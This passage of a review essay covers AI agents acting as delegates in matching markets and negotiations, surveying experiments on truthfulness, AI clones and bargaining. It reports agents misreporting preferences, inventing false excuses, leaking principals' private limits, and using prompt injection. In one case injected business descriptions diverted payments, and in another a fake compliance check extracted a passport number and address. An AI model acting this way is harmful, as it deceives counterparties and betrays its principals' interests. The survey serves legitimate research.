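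A more serious limitation is that the computer used receivers' true rankings instead of having them submit their own. The 95% figure therefore does not show whether a firm's delegate would truncate its list when doing so would benefit the firm.

### Lies that paid and lies that backfired

The models misreported most under the Boston mechanism, which often helps the agent who misreports. In the market above, if w5 reports honestly, she applies to f3, loses to w4, and ends up with f5, her last choice. If she lists f4 first instead, f4 accepts her over w3, so she gets her fourth choice and w3 drops from her own first choice to her last. The model playing w5 often misreported in this market, and when it did, it usually got at least as good a partner as it would have if every agent had been honest.

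Lying was much less effective under the efficiency-adjusted rule. In two of the five sets of preferences, someone could gain by lying, but even there the models that misreported often did worse. Hoshino and colleagues could not tell whether the models had misunderstood the rule or overthought it. Either way, these failures weaken the paper's claim that the models are simply more rational than people, because a rational participant who could not find a helpful lie would have told the truth.

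The scoring also has a weakness, because it compares each outcome with the one that would have followed if everybody had been honest. A worker who lies might do better than that benchmark only because somebody else lied. A cleaner test would hold the other reports fixed and replace only the worker's with a truthful one.

Top trading cycles was the clearest exception to the theory. Although it is strategy-proof, Gemini's truth-telling rate under it was mostly between 70% and 90%, lower than under the efficiency-adjusted rule. GPT-5.2 was more truthful under top trading cycles than under the efficiency-adjusted rule. Rates in the human experiments that the paper cites are roughly similar to Gemini's, ranging from 56% to 96%. The paper suggests that the procedure may be hard to follow, which fits the near-perfect results for the much simpler random serial dictatorship.

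Small rates of misreporting add up when a good match depends on everyone reporting truthfully. If each of five workers is truthful 80% of the time, independently, all five are truthful in about a third of markets. This may help explain why top trading cycles, which is always efficient when everyone is truthful, produced an efficient matching in fewer than half the trials in some job-market settings.

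With identical preferences and rules, truth-telling averaged about 4 percentage points lower when the prompt described job seekers and companies than when it described students and schools, and the share of efficient matchings was about 7 points lower. The drop appeared mainly in GPT-5.2, and it affected deferred acceptance as well as the more complicated rules. One guess is that text about job hunting is full of advice on tactics and the model learned to use them, but the experiment did not test this. The wording effect is a problem for anyone building delegates for hiring, since a provider can't avoid telling a delegate that it is looking for a job.

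### Why people misreport when honesty is best

Participants may not see why a strategy-proof rule makes honesty safe. In 2017, the economist Shengwu Li proposed a stricter standard, obvious strategy-proofness. It requires that, at every point where an honest participant has to choose, the worst result that can follow from the honest choice is at least as good as the best result that can follow from any other choice (Zhang, 2026, *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement*).

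Deferred acceptance fails the test even in the market with two workers and two firms. Suppose w1 truthfully lists f1 and then f2. At worst, she gets f2 or nobody. If she lies and lists f2 first, at best she gets f1, because f2 might turn her down. The best result of lying is therefore better than the worst result of honesty. To see that honesty is still better, she has to check each case and notice that whenever the lie would get her f1, the truth would too.

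Serial dictatorship meets Li's standard if each worker waits for her turn and picks from the firms that are left. She gets whatever she picks, so she should pick her favourite. If she must submit a full ranking in advance, serial dictatorship fails the standard for the same reason as deferred acceptance. Hoshino and colleagues asked for full rankings under every rule, so the standard cannot explain why their models were almost perfectly honest under serial dictatorship and less so under top trading cycles.

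It may not explain all of human behaviour either. The usual evidence comes from auctions in which the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, so bidding one's true value is always best. People bid more truthfully when the price rises step by step and they decide when to drop out, which meets Li's standard, than when they submit a sealed bid. Zhang cites an experiment that tested the features of the rising-price format separately. About half the improvement came from showing people a rising price after they had submitted a sealed bid, which does not meet the standard. Letting them decide as the price rose, which does meet it, added a further 12%, which was not statistically significant.

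Zhang argues that people can also find the honest choice by comparing similar options. Suppose a worker considers swapping two neighbouring firms on her list. The swap changes her result only if both firms would take her, and then she wants the better one first. By repeating this comparison, she can get from any list to her true one. This works in deferred acceptance, top trading cycles and serial dictatorship when every such swap could matter, so the honest choice may be hard to find partly because of how a mechanism presents the options.

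Many human mistakes are also harmless. *Stable Matching with Mistaken Agents* (Artemov, Che and He, 2023) brings together studies of real admissions in Hungary, Australia and Israel that looked for applicants who made the clear error of ranking a course without a scholarship above the same course with one. Between 17% and 35% of the applicants who could have made this error did so. But correcting it would have changed the assignment in only 1% to 20% of those cases, largely because the applicants would not have received the scholarship anyway.

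Artemov and colleagues prove that in large markets, under fairly mild conditions, almost everyone can misreport in such harmless ways and the matching will still be close to stable. Something similar seems to have happened with the models. If workers tell the truth 95% of the time and misreports are independent, about a quarter of five-worker markets contain at least one misreport, yet deferred acceptance was stable in at least 86% of trials. In the market above, w1 could leave f1 off her list and still end up at f5, but the strict measure would count that as a lie.

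### Telling participants that honesty is safe

If participants misreport because they cannot see why honesty is best, telling them might be enough. *Transparency and Fairness in School Choice Mechanisms* (Hermstrüwer, 2019) found that explaining the best strategy to people made them more truthful under deferred acceptance. Under the Boston mechanism, where the best strategy may be to lie, such advice did not make people more likely to use the best strategy.

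The same approach worked on language models. In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) had four older models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B) play students in markets with four students and four schools, under deferred acceptance. The submitted lists put an average of 4.2% of school pairs in the wrong order, with model averages ranging from 1.0% for GPT-4o to 7.6% for Gemini. Any untruthful list gets at least one of the six pairs wrong, so at least three-quarters of the lists were entirely truthful.

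Adding two sentences to the prompt, explaining that a rejection only redirects an application and never removes the student from consideration, cut the error to 0.2%. Prompting the models to think more about strategy raised it. The error rose to 7.8% when Zhu and colleagues asked the models to consider where they would apply after a first rejection, and to 9.1% when the prompt asked what the other students might expect them to do. For Gemma, the second prompt raised the error from 2.6% to 14.3%. Neither consideration should matter under a strategy-proof rule. The prompts apparently gave the models reasons to doubt an honest list without helping them recognize that it was safe.

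Zhu and colleagues also tested a version of deferred acceptance that meets Li's standard. Such a version exists only for certain kinds of school priorities. It asks students one at a time whether a particular school is their favourite among those left. Two models made no errors, Gemma got 1.4% of its decisions wrong and Claude 8.2%. These rates count single decisions, so they cannot be compared with the errors in full rankings, and it remains unclear whether the simpler format helped. It did help in auctions, where the comparison is fair. The average bid there moved from $2.67 below the bidder's true value to about $0.50 below.

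Newer models have since surpassed all those in these matching tests. A stronger model should find it easier to see that honesty is safe under a strategy-proof rule, but also easier to find a lie that benefits it under the Boston mechanism or on the receiving side of deferred acceptance. Zhu and colleagues tested some newer models, but only in auctions. Without any help, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash bid within an average of 3 cents of their true values. This result does not reliably extend to matching, since Gemini 2.5 Flash also misreported often under top trading cycles.

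The newer models were not all reliable under every wording either. Claude Sonnet 5 bid its exact value under one description of the payment rule, but when the prompt described the same rule in different terms, its bids were off by an average of $8.70 on items worth at most $49. In many cases it had correctly worked out the best bid for a different kind of auction. The change in wording did not affect the two GPT-5 models.

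In both matching experiments, the prompt contained the true ranking, so a model could report truthfully by copying it. An agent acting for a real job seeker would first have to work out that person's true ranking.

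## How well can a delegate know whom its principal would choose?

A delegate can misrepresent its principal by mistake if it gets the principal's preferences wrong. Such errors are hard to avoid because people often know whose company they enjoy without being able to say why. In *Artificial Intelligence Clones*, Liang (2025) asks whether an AI's ability to search a huge number of candidates makes up for its imperfect understanding of people.

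### People as points on a line

In Liang's model each person is a point, and each coordinate is an attribute, such as sense of humour or attitude to punctuality. The searcher wants the partner whose point is closest to their own. An AI clone is a copy of a person's point with a random error added to every coordinate. The errors follow a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ. On the AI platform, the searcher gets the person whose clone is closest to the searcher's clone. The alternative is to meet m random people and choose the closest.

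If people differ in one attribute, with the searcher at 0 and everyone else spread evenly between −1 and 1, a random person is more than a distance r away with probability 1 − r. All m people the searcher meets are therefore more than r away with probability (1 − r)^m. Integrating this over r from 0 to 1 gives the expected distance to the closest person, 1/(m + 1). The expected distance is 0.25 after three meetings and 0.1 after nine, and it approaches zero as the number of meetings grows.

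Clone search has a limit. If a candidate is really at X, the gap between the two clones is X + Z, where Z is the difference between their errors. Each error has variance σ², so Z has variance 2σ². Even with unlimited candidates, the platform can do no better than find a clone for which X + Z = 0. That candidate may still be some way from the searcher, because the errors may have cancelled out a real difference. All positions were equally likely at the start, so the probable values of X now follow the bell curve of Z, cut off at −1 and 1. The expected distance is

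E(|X| given X + Z = 0) = (2σ/√π) × (1 − e^(−1/(4σ²))) / erf(1/(2σ)),

where erf(1/(2σ)) is the probability that Z lies between −1 and 1. When σ is small, this is about 1.13σ.

| σ | Correlation between clones and people | Best expected distance from clone search | Meetings needed to beat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.996 | 0.056 | 17 |
| 0.1 | 0.985 | 0.113 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.423 | 2 |

With σ = 0.1, eight meetings give an expected distance of 0.111, just below the platform's 0.113. With σ = 0.5, two meetings give 0.333, well below the platform's 0.423. A larger pool cannot lower the platform's limit, but Liang shows that the limit falls to zero as the clones' errors vanish.

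### Why two meetings can be enough

Liang's main theorem says that with enough attributes, two meetings beat clone search over any number of people, however small σ is.

With k attributes, people are spread evenly through a k-dimensional ball of radius 1. A random person is within distance r of the searcher with probability r^k, which shrinks fast as k grows. With 100 attributes, only about one person in 38,000 is within 0.9. The expected distance to one randomly met person is k/(k + 1). Meeting a second person and choosing the closer of the two reduces the expected distance by k/((2k + 1)(k + 1)), or roughly 1/(2k) when k is large.

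As k grows, the second meeting helps less, but the platform's advantage over a single random meeting shrinks even faster. Even after a perfect clone match, X is still distributed like Z, but cut off at the edge of the ball. Nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball is close to its edge, where the bell curve changes very little compared with the growth in volume. So the person behind the perfect clone is hardly closer than someone picked at random.

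The crossover in Liang's formulas is at about 145 attributes for σ = 0.1 and about 600 for σ = 0.05. Liang also simulated a platform with 10,000 candidates, where two meetings did better with 150 or more attributes. The figure of 150 is only illustrative, because the results do not fit the noise level the paper gives for them.

The theorem is less damning than it sounds, partly because the differences at the crossover are tiny. With 145 attributes and σ = 0.1, the expected distance is 0.993 after one random meeting and 0.990 after either two meetings or an unlimited search with clones. The other reason is that the clones get worse as attributes are added. The error on each attribute stays the same, but people differ less on each one because they must all fit inside the same ball. At 145 attributes, the error is larger than the typical difference between people, and the correlation between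 clones and people on each attribute has fallen from 0.985 to about 0.64.

It may therefore be more useful to ask how strongly clones correlate with people than how many attributes matter. When there are many attributes, two meetings do better than a pool of clones if that correlation is below roughly 0.63. If the correlation stayed at 0.9, a large enough pool would do far better than two meetings, although with hundreds of attributes the pool might have to be larger than the world's population.

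### People with more data get more matches

Some people give a platform years of messages and others almost nothing. Liang models this with two groups of equal size that have the same mix of personalities but different σ. Larger errors scatter clones more widely, so fewer clones from the data-poor group land very close to the searcher's clone.

In a very large pool, each group's share of matches is proportional to the probability that Z has length below 1 for that group. Suppose σ is 0.1 for the data-rich group, which includes the searcher, and 0.5 for the data-poor group. The data-rich group then supplies 51% of the searcher's matches when there is one attribute and 96% when there are ten.

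This selection helps the searcher, because a close match with a clone is better evidence of a close match with the person when the clone is accurate. It hurts candidates with little data who would have suited the searcher just as well, which gives them a reason to hand over more data even if they would prefer not to.

### Testing the assumptions

Liang assumes that a meeting reveals exactly how compatible two people are, but real interviews and first dates are also misleading. If the model included these errors, the result of choosing the best of m meetings would level off too, and the comparison would depend on which errors were larger.

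The model also has only one searcher, whom the chosen person cannot refuse. Liang argues that requiring mutual consent would favour meetings further, because everyone on a platform is compared with far more rivals. This is plausible, but Liang does not work out a full two-sided model. However, closeness is mutual in this model, so a person who really is close to the searcher has some reason to accept.

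The assumption that clones' errors are independent also matters. Hadfield and Koh point out that when AI agents shop for people, their mistakes need not distort prices if the market is large and the mistakes are independent and average out to zero. This helps less in a matching market, where each person gets one partner and has no other matches to average over. Errors that all clones share can do less harm than independent ones. For example, if every clone is too agreeable by the same amount, the distances between clones do not change. But if a model makes every clone more like the same typical person, real differences shrink while random errors remain, which has the same effect as a larger σ.

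The most important omission for actual services is the shortlist. Jack & Jill and Known use AI to propose candidates, whom people then meet. Liang conjectures that with many attributes, a shortlist of m people is hardly better than m random people, so searchers would rather meet m + 1 people at random. With one attribute, the value of a shortlist depends on how accurate the clones are. The following figures assume an unlimited pool and independent errors. With σ = 0.1, the best of eight shortlisted people is at an expected distance of about 0.02, compared with 0.11 for the best of eight random people. With σ = 0.5, the best of two shortlisted people is at about 0.27, slightly worse than the best of three random people at 0.25. Fairly accurate clones can therefore be very useful for choosing whom to meet, even when they should not make the final choice.

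### How closely do models imitate particular people?

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran the largest direct test of this. They built an AI "digital twin" of each person from that person's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, abilities and economic preferences. The people and their twins then answered the same new questions in 19 studies with 164 outcomes. Accuracy is 1 minus the average gap between a person's answer and their twin's, as a share of the scale. Correlation measures whether the twins reproduce the differences between people.

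| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation with the person |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| All 500 or so answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The twins were no more accurate with the hundreds of extra answers than with 14 demographic facts alone, although the correlation improved. Their answers were also closer to those of the same model with no personal information than to those of the people they imitated. In 154 of the 164 outcomes, the twins' answers varied less than the human answers. This pull towards a typical person makes clones harder to tell apart.

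A correlation of 0.20 is far too low for clone search. In Liang's model, two random meetings would beat an unlimited search with clones this inaccurate, whether there was one attribute or hundreds. The comparison is rough because the correlation is for survey answers, not the traits that matter in a partner. People also answer the same question differently from one week to the next, which limits how high any twin's correlation can be.

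Peng and colleagues cite an earlier study that reported a higher score, 85% accuracy, for twins built from two-hour interviews. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) explains that researchers calculate such scores by dividing the twin's accuracy by the accuracy with which people reproduce their own answers two weeks later. This allows for human inconsistency, but a twin can still score well by giving typical answers. In the personality prediction tests in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), many models likewise had low average errors because they stayed close to the population average. The clearest signs of individual prediction came from GPT-4 on some traits.

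Newer models may do better, but GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did not in Peng and colleagues' tests, where the best correlation, 0.23, came from the older GPT-4.1. The twins were less accurate for people with less education and lower incomes. If delegates have the same weakness, these people are in the position of Liang's data-poor group, even if they share as much data as everyone else.

Imitating how someone talks seems easier. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, devised the Personal Imitation Game, in which a judge chats with two players and decides which one is a particular person they know. The AI player, which used Gemini 1.5 Pro, imitated the paper's lead author from an archive of 434,085 messages, a personality test and a 2,400-word autobiography. The author's friends picked the AI over another friend pretending to be him in 7 of 10 rounds, but picked the author over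 the AI in 13 of 20.

Neither result differs reliably from chance, and the experiment tested imitations of only one person. In the earlier rounds between humans, players mostly relied on word choice, typing habits and signs of personality, and seldom on values or preferences. An AI could therefore do well at this game without knowing whom the author would want to date or hire. Some friends did notice a gap of this kind. One said the author would have pushed back against an insult that the AI ignored.

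Wellyanto and colleagues also describe the Individual Turing Test, in which AI imitations of people failed to convince acquaintances but did much better with strangers. In a matching market, the people on the other side are usually strangers, who would find it hard to notice that a delegate has misjudged its principal.

### Stable for the reports, unstable for the people

A clearinghouse can guarantee that a matching is stable only for the rankings it receives. Suppose that, in the earlier market of two workers and two firms, w1 really prefers f2 to f1. Everyone else's preferences are as before: w2 also prefers f2, f1 prefers w2, and f2 prefers w1. The only stable matching is then w1 with f2 and w2 with f1.

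Now suppose w1's delegate mistakenly ranks f1 first. With workers proposing, w1 goes to f1, w2 goes to f2, and the procedure ends. This match has no blocking pair under the submitted rankings. But w1 actually prefers f2, and f2 prefers her to w2, so w1 and f2 are a blocking pair under their true preferences. They may undo the match if they meet, but if their delegates did all the screening, they may never learn that they prefer each other.

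A deliberate misreport is at least an attempt to get the principal a better partner, whereas w1's delegate has gained nothing for her.

Classifying matchings as stable or unstable is less useful when preferences are uncertain. In *Modeling and Solving Stable Matching under Probabilistic Preferences with Large Language Models*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose measuring a matching's instability by its expected number of blocking pairs instead. They take every two people who could be matched but are not, multiply the probabilities that each would leave their current partner for the other, and add up the products.

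Suppose everyone in the example would switch to a partner they like better with probability 0.8, and to one they like less with probability 0.2. In the mistaken matching, w1 and f2 would both gain by switching, which contributes 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. For w2 and f1, only f1 would gain, which contributes 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The total is 0.80. For the matching that is stable under the true preferences, the total is 0.20, so it is much safer but not certain to last.

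Kong and colleagues applied this measure to 21 groups from a speed-dating experiment. They compared ordinary deferred acceptance with a version in which receivers accept or reject offers at random, with probabilities that depend on how much they like each proposer. The random version had fewer expected blocking pairs in most groups. This is weak evidence for using it, because the comparison used the best of several runs. The switching probabilities also came from language models, not from the daters, and the measure assumes that two people's decisions to switch are independent.

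Kong and colleagues' results also suggest that a delegate's standards may come partly from its model. They estimated how good a partner had to be, on a ten-point scale, for each model to value a match as much as staying single. The threshold was 1.1 for GPT-4 Turbo and 3.6 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. In a matching market, this threshold determines which partners are acceptable, so two principals with the same tastes could submit lists of different lengths because they used different models.

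### Asking before or after a meeting

So far we have assumed that the principal has a true ranking for the delegate to discover. A principal who has not met the candidates may not have one yet, in which case no questionnaire can reveal it.

Fan, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference to Reciprocity*, simulated a marriage market of 50 men and 50 women, based on Chinese census data, in which no one ranked partners in advance. Each person met a few possible partners at a time and could use a language model's score for a partner only after meeting them. People proposed to those they liked better than their current partner, and learned from the replies who was likely to accept. Couples could split up for a better offer until they settled permanently.

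Total satisfaction with partners was 56.0, about 2% higher than the 54.9 under deferred acceptance with full rankings. But there were an average of 16 blocking pairs, compared with none under deferred acceptance, and about 16,600 proposals instead of 873. Experience of who tends to accept did little to help an individual. When Fan and colleagues gave one man at a time what the men had learned in earlier simulations, 11 of the 50 got a better partner, 13 got a worse one and the rest saw no change.

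The simulation shows that a market can produce good matches without asking anyone for a complete ranking, but it does not test how well delegates would cope with preferences that form when people meet. The language model scored every possible couple before the matching began, so the meetings only revealed fixed preferences. The same scores served as the measure of satisfaction, so any errors in the model's judgement of what a person wants would not show up in the results.

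Reactions to particular candidates may still be a better guide than general questions. Using the speed-dating data, Kong and colleagues had a model predict a dater's overall rating of a partner from the dater's ratings of that partner on six qualities, such as attractiveness and shared interests. The predictions had a correlation of 0.66 with the actual ratings, compared with the 0.20 that Peng and colleagues got from 500 general questions. The gap exaggerates the benefit, because someone who rates a partner highly on six qualities will usually like them overall, which makes the prediction much easier. But the result suggests that a delegate could learn more by asking its principal to react to a few real candidates than by lengthening the questionnaire. Reacting to candidates would take the principal time, and the six ratings came from people who had already spent four minutes with each partner.

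## What happens when delegates search and bargain without a clearinghouse?

Without a clearinghouse, a delegate has to search for partners, decide whom to contact and settle the terms itself. Hoshino and colleagues studied free negotiations in matching markets, but most experiments on this kind of delegation involve buying and selling. In those experiments, AI agents close deals easily but often accept worse terms than they could have had, and the side with the better model tends to gain at the other's expense.

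### Searching a large market

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market built at Microsoft. Assistant agents act for customers, and service agents act for businesses. An assistant can search a directory, exchange messages and pay for an offer. Service agents answer questions and make offers, but they cannot approach a customer first. The larger markets had 100 customers and 300 businesses, which were either Mexican restaurants or contractors.

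A customer gains only from a purchase that meets every requirement. The customer's utility is

U = V × F − P,

where V is the value of having the need met, F is 1 if the purchase meets it in full and 0 if not, and P is the price. Bansal and colleagues set V at twice the average price of the items requested. Suppose a customer wants a dish that costs $10 on average, in a restaurant with live music. V is then $20. Buying the dish for $9 in a restaurant with music gives a utility of $11, and buying it for $9 in a restaurant without music gives −$9. Search results show only names and descriptions, so the assistant has to ask about the rest.

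When the researchers gave each assistant the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the highest possible total utility. Results were worse when the assistants had to write their own searches and page through the results, but the commercial models still did better than a shopper who bought the cheapest match, knowing every menu and price but nothing about amenities.

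Longer lists of search results made the assistants' choices worse. In the restaurant market, going from three results to 100 lowered total utility by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 (with minimal reasoning) and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them but did not choose better. In Liang's model of AI clones, a larger pool can only help the searcher, because the platform always finds the closest clone. These assistants were not guaranteed to find the best match, and the extra candidates seem to have distracted them.

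### Taking the first offer

Bansal and colleagues suspect that the assistants' tendency to accept early offers explains part of this decline. Depending on the model and the market, assistants accepted the first offer 60% to 100% of the time and rarely accepted the third. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always accepted the first offer in some conditions. GPT-4.1 did so least often in the contractor market, where it accepted the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13% of the time.

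The assistants' habit of not waiting is harmless if the offers are equally good. The businesses were identical in a related test of whether list order mattered, and the offers here may have been just as similar. Utility fell as the lists got longer, which is better evidence of harm, though the fall may have other causes too.

In a matching market, the same habit can produce a blocking pair. Suppose that both workers want f2, and that f2 prefers w1. If w2's delegate writes a few seconds before w1's and f2's delegate accepts the first suitable candidate, f2 gets w2 and w1 is left with f1. w1 and f2 then form a blocking pair, because they prefer each other to their matches. Under deferred acceptance, f2 would have held w2's proposal and dropped it when w1's arrived. If delegates on the receiving side behave like these assistants, a candidate may benefit more from a fast delegate than from a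 good record.

Newer models also seem to settle too easily. Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* tests agents that arrange meetings and buy products for a user. Microsoft reports that models including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash completed nearly every task but often left their users with a poor deal or an inconvenient meeting time. Telling the agents to act in the user's best interest helped but didn't solve the problem.

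Bansal and colleagues also let businesses cheat in their descriptions. Some invented awards or customer reviews, some spread scare stories about their rivals, and others used prompt injection, planting instructions to the AI in ordinary text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted, though the most aggressive injection had some effect on Gemini in the restaurant market. GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B were much easier to fool, and an injection often led them to send all their payments to the cheating business. Candidates will try the same tactics on recruiters' delegates, so how well a job market works may depend on which models employers use.

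### When one side has the better model

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested delegates with real people and real belongings. Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each person then got a Claude agent with $100 to spend, and the agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack without consulting anyone.

Anthropic ran four copies of this market in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Participants did not know about this difference, or which market was real. The real market was one of the two all-Opus ones. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then met to exchange the goods.

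The table compares the results of people who had an Opus agent with those of people who had a Haiku agent. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the model had no effect.

| Outcome | Difference with Opus | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance of selling a listed item | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
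| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with each deal (1 to 7) | 0.22 higher | 0.378 |

These differences are large for a market where the median price was $12 and the average participant took part in about five deals. One broken folding bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and for $38 when Haiku was. The price estimates may be somewhat too high, because they cover only completed sales and Opus may have been better at finding keen buyers.

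People with the weaker agent, Haiku, did not seem to notice. They gave their deals an average fairness rating of 4.06, against 4.05 for Opus, on a scale where 4 is perfectly balanced. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 ranked their Haiku results higher. With so few people, this split is consistent with either no preference or a fairly strong preference for Opus. These participants could compare their results from all four markets, whereas a job seeker sees only one outcome and would find it much harder to tell that a better delegate could have got a higher salary.

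In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) found a similar imbalance when older models haggled over electronics, vehicles and houses. When DeepSeek-R1 played both sides, the buyer's discount averaged 6.1% of the list price. When GPT-3.5 replaced it as the seller, the discount rose to 17.4% and the average sale price fell by 14%. When GPT-3.5 was the buyer instead, the average price rose by only 2%. Average prices were above $1 million, so these price changes mostly reflect the houses.

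This kind of price advantage comes at the other side's expense, so it disappears if everyone upgrades. People may still feel forced to pay for the best model to avoid having the weaker agent.

### Why appoint a delegate unlike yourself?

A principal can also seek an advantage by changing what the delegate wants, as in Schelling's point about sending a representative who is less keen on a deal. Hadfield and Koh suggest treating this as a two-stage game in which the principals choose their delegates' preferences and the delegates then bargain.

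Suppose w1 would take a job at f1 for any salary above $40,000, and f1 would pay her up to $60,000, so they have $20,000 to share. Assume each delegate has a limit beyond which it walks away, and two delegates settle halfway between their limits. If both delegates have the same preferences as their principals, they agree on $50,000.

Now w1 appoints a tougher delegate that prefers no deal to anything below $52,000. The halfway point between $52,000 and $60,000 is $56,000, so her gain rises from $10,000 to $16,000. Firm f1 can do the same with a delegate that refuses to pay more than $48,000.

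| w1's delegate | f1's delegate | Salary | Gain to w1 | Gain to f1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same preferences as w1 | Same preferences as f1 | $50,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Tough | Same preferences as f1 | $56,000 | $16,000 | $4,000 |
| Same preferences as w1 | Tough | $44,000 | $4,000 | $16,000 |
| Tough | Tough | No deal | $0 | $0 |

Two tough delegates reach no deal, because one insists on at least $52,000 and the other on at most $48,000. This is a game of chicken, like the one between participants who truncate their lists. If neither principal knows the other's choice, in one equilibrium each picks a tough delegate with probability 0.6. A tough delegate then gains its principal $16,000 with probability 0.4, an average of $6,400. A delegate with its principal's own preferences gains $10,000 with probability 0.4 and $4,000 with probability 0.6, which also averages $6,400, so neither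 principal has a reason to change. But the talks fail 36% of the time, and each side averages $3,600 less than the $10,000 it would gain if neither delegate were tough.

Small steps can lead to the same trouble. Each $1,000 that w1 adds to her delegate's limit raises her salary by $500, as long as a deal is still possible. Both principals therefore want a slightly tougher delegate until the two limits meet. After that, a small misjudgement by either side ends the talks without a deal.

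Holding out for a higher salary is riskier when the firm has other candidates. If f1 had no other candidate, a delegate that refused anything below $55,000 would get w1 a salary of $57,500. But suppose f1 could hire w2 instead and be $6,000 better off than with nobody. It would then pay w1 at most $54,000, and the same delegate would lose her the job.

The tough delegate also complicates the idea of faithfulness. It turns down $48,000, which w1 would have accepted, so at that moment it is not doing what she wants. She may still have been right to appoint it, because its willingness to walk away raises the offer, provided f1's delegate believes the limit is real.

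Talks can fail even when neither delegate is tough. Xie (2026), in *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*, shows that two agents with the same rule for sharing the gains may fail to trade because they estimate the value differently. In the salary example, suppose both delegates want an even split, but w1's delegate thinks f1 would pay up to $70,000 and so asks for $55,000. Firm f1's delegate knows the limit is $60,000 and offers no more than $50,000, so they reach no deal.

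### Does toughness pay in practice?

In *Project Deal*, telling AI agents to bargain hard had little effect. Sellers who asked for aggressive tactics got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from their higher asking prices. Buyers who asked for aggressive tactics did not pay less. Anthropic notes that this is hard to reconcile with earlier research by Imas, Lee and Misra, which found that people's prompts did affect how well their agents performed.

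Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) is a sequel without money, in which agents traded books for employees. The researchers re-ran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions, and again found that the model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. Agents told to be ruthless did slightly better, according to 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese news report. Some of the more cooperative agents accepted books that their principals had ranked lower so that everyone would get one. This was faithful delegation only if their principals would have agreed to it.

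A delegate that never concedes does badly against an opponent that is willing to leave. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) tested a simple rule-based negotiator that never conceded, and its opponent walked away in 97% of cases. The opponent was scripted to end the talks after repeated unreasonable demands, so the exact figure depends on how many the script allowed.

These results do not rule out the race to the bottom that Hadfield and Koh fear. Telling an agent to be aggressive may change its tone more than its limit, whereas the delegate in the salary example really would rather have no deal than one past its limit. A provider could build such a delegate by putting a fixed limit in the software.

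### Leaks and false claims

If w1's delegate reveals that she would accept $40,000, f1 has no reason to offer much more. Liu measured how often 17 open-weight models make this mistake in simulated disputes and sales across 18 settings, including talks with recruiters. Depending on the model, they told the other side their principal's limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations. Sixteen of the 17 did this more often than they agreed to terms beyond the limit.

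Across all the models, 48% of agreements involved at least one serious failure, meaning that the agent had accepted terms worse than the limit, acted without a required approval or disclosed something private. The best model, Gemma-4-26B-A4B, reached the right outcome without any such failure in 75% of cases, and the weakest models in 6%. A hand-written program did so in 92%, although its designer knew how the test had been built. Liu did not test the strongest commercial models, which may well do better.

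How much a leak hurts depends on the opponent. Liu's program normally captured 70% of the available gain, but adding one sentence that revealed its limit reduced this to zero. The drop was inevitable because the scripted opponent always offered exactly the limit it had been told. AI opponents often exploit a leak less. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) found that agents that knew the other side's limit made softer opening offers and conceded more than agents that did not, so the information did not get them a better price.

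Zhu, Sun and colleagues found that some buyers' agents revealed their budgets when asked, despite an instruction not to do so unless necessary. Sellers' agents then raised their prices towards that figure, in some cases above the list price, and the buyers' agents accepted. A budget can affect the result even if it is not disclosed. Buyers' agents with generous budgets bargained less, and their average discounts were up to 9 percentage points smaller. A job seeker who tells her agent the lowest salary she would accept could therefore end up with a lower salary even if the agent keeps that figure secret, because it may stop bargaining once an offer meets her minimum.

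Delegates can also mislead each other. *PieArena* (2026), a benchmark for negotiating agents, counts an agent as lying when it states as fact an invented authority or constraint, a false account of its own limits or alternatives, or an incorrect version of a fixed rule. A delegate that makes up a rival job offer is lying by this definition, as is an employer's delegate that falsely claims its boss has capped the salary.

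Agents sometimes make false claims that are not bargaining tactics. In *Project Deal*, one employee's agent arranged for a colleague to spend a day with her dog. During the exchange, an agent apologised for a late reply and said it had been busy moving into a new home. Anthropic thinks Claude was playing the part of a person chatting online. The false excuse did no harm here, but a recruiter who read something similar would take it as a fact about the candidate.

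Some agents attack the other delegate. Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School has run more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents, including some over employment contracts. 凤凰网 reports that one agent tried prompt injection to make its opponent reveal private information. Liu found that such attacks worked in 5% to 57% of cases, depending on the model. In one attack, a message disguised as an automated compliance check got an agent to hand over its principal's passport number and home address.

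### From goods to jobs and dates

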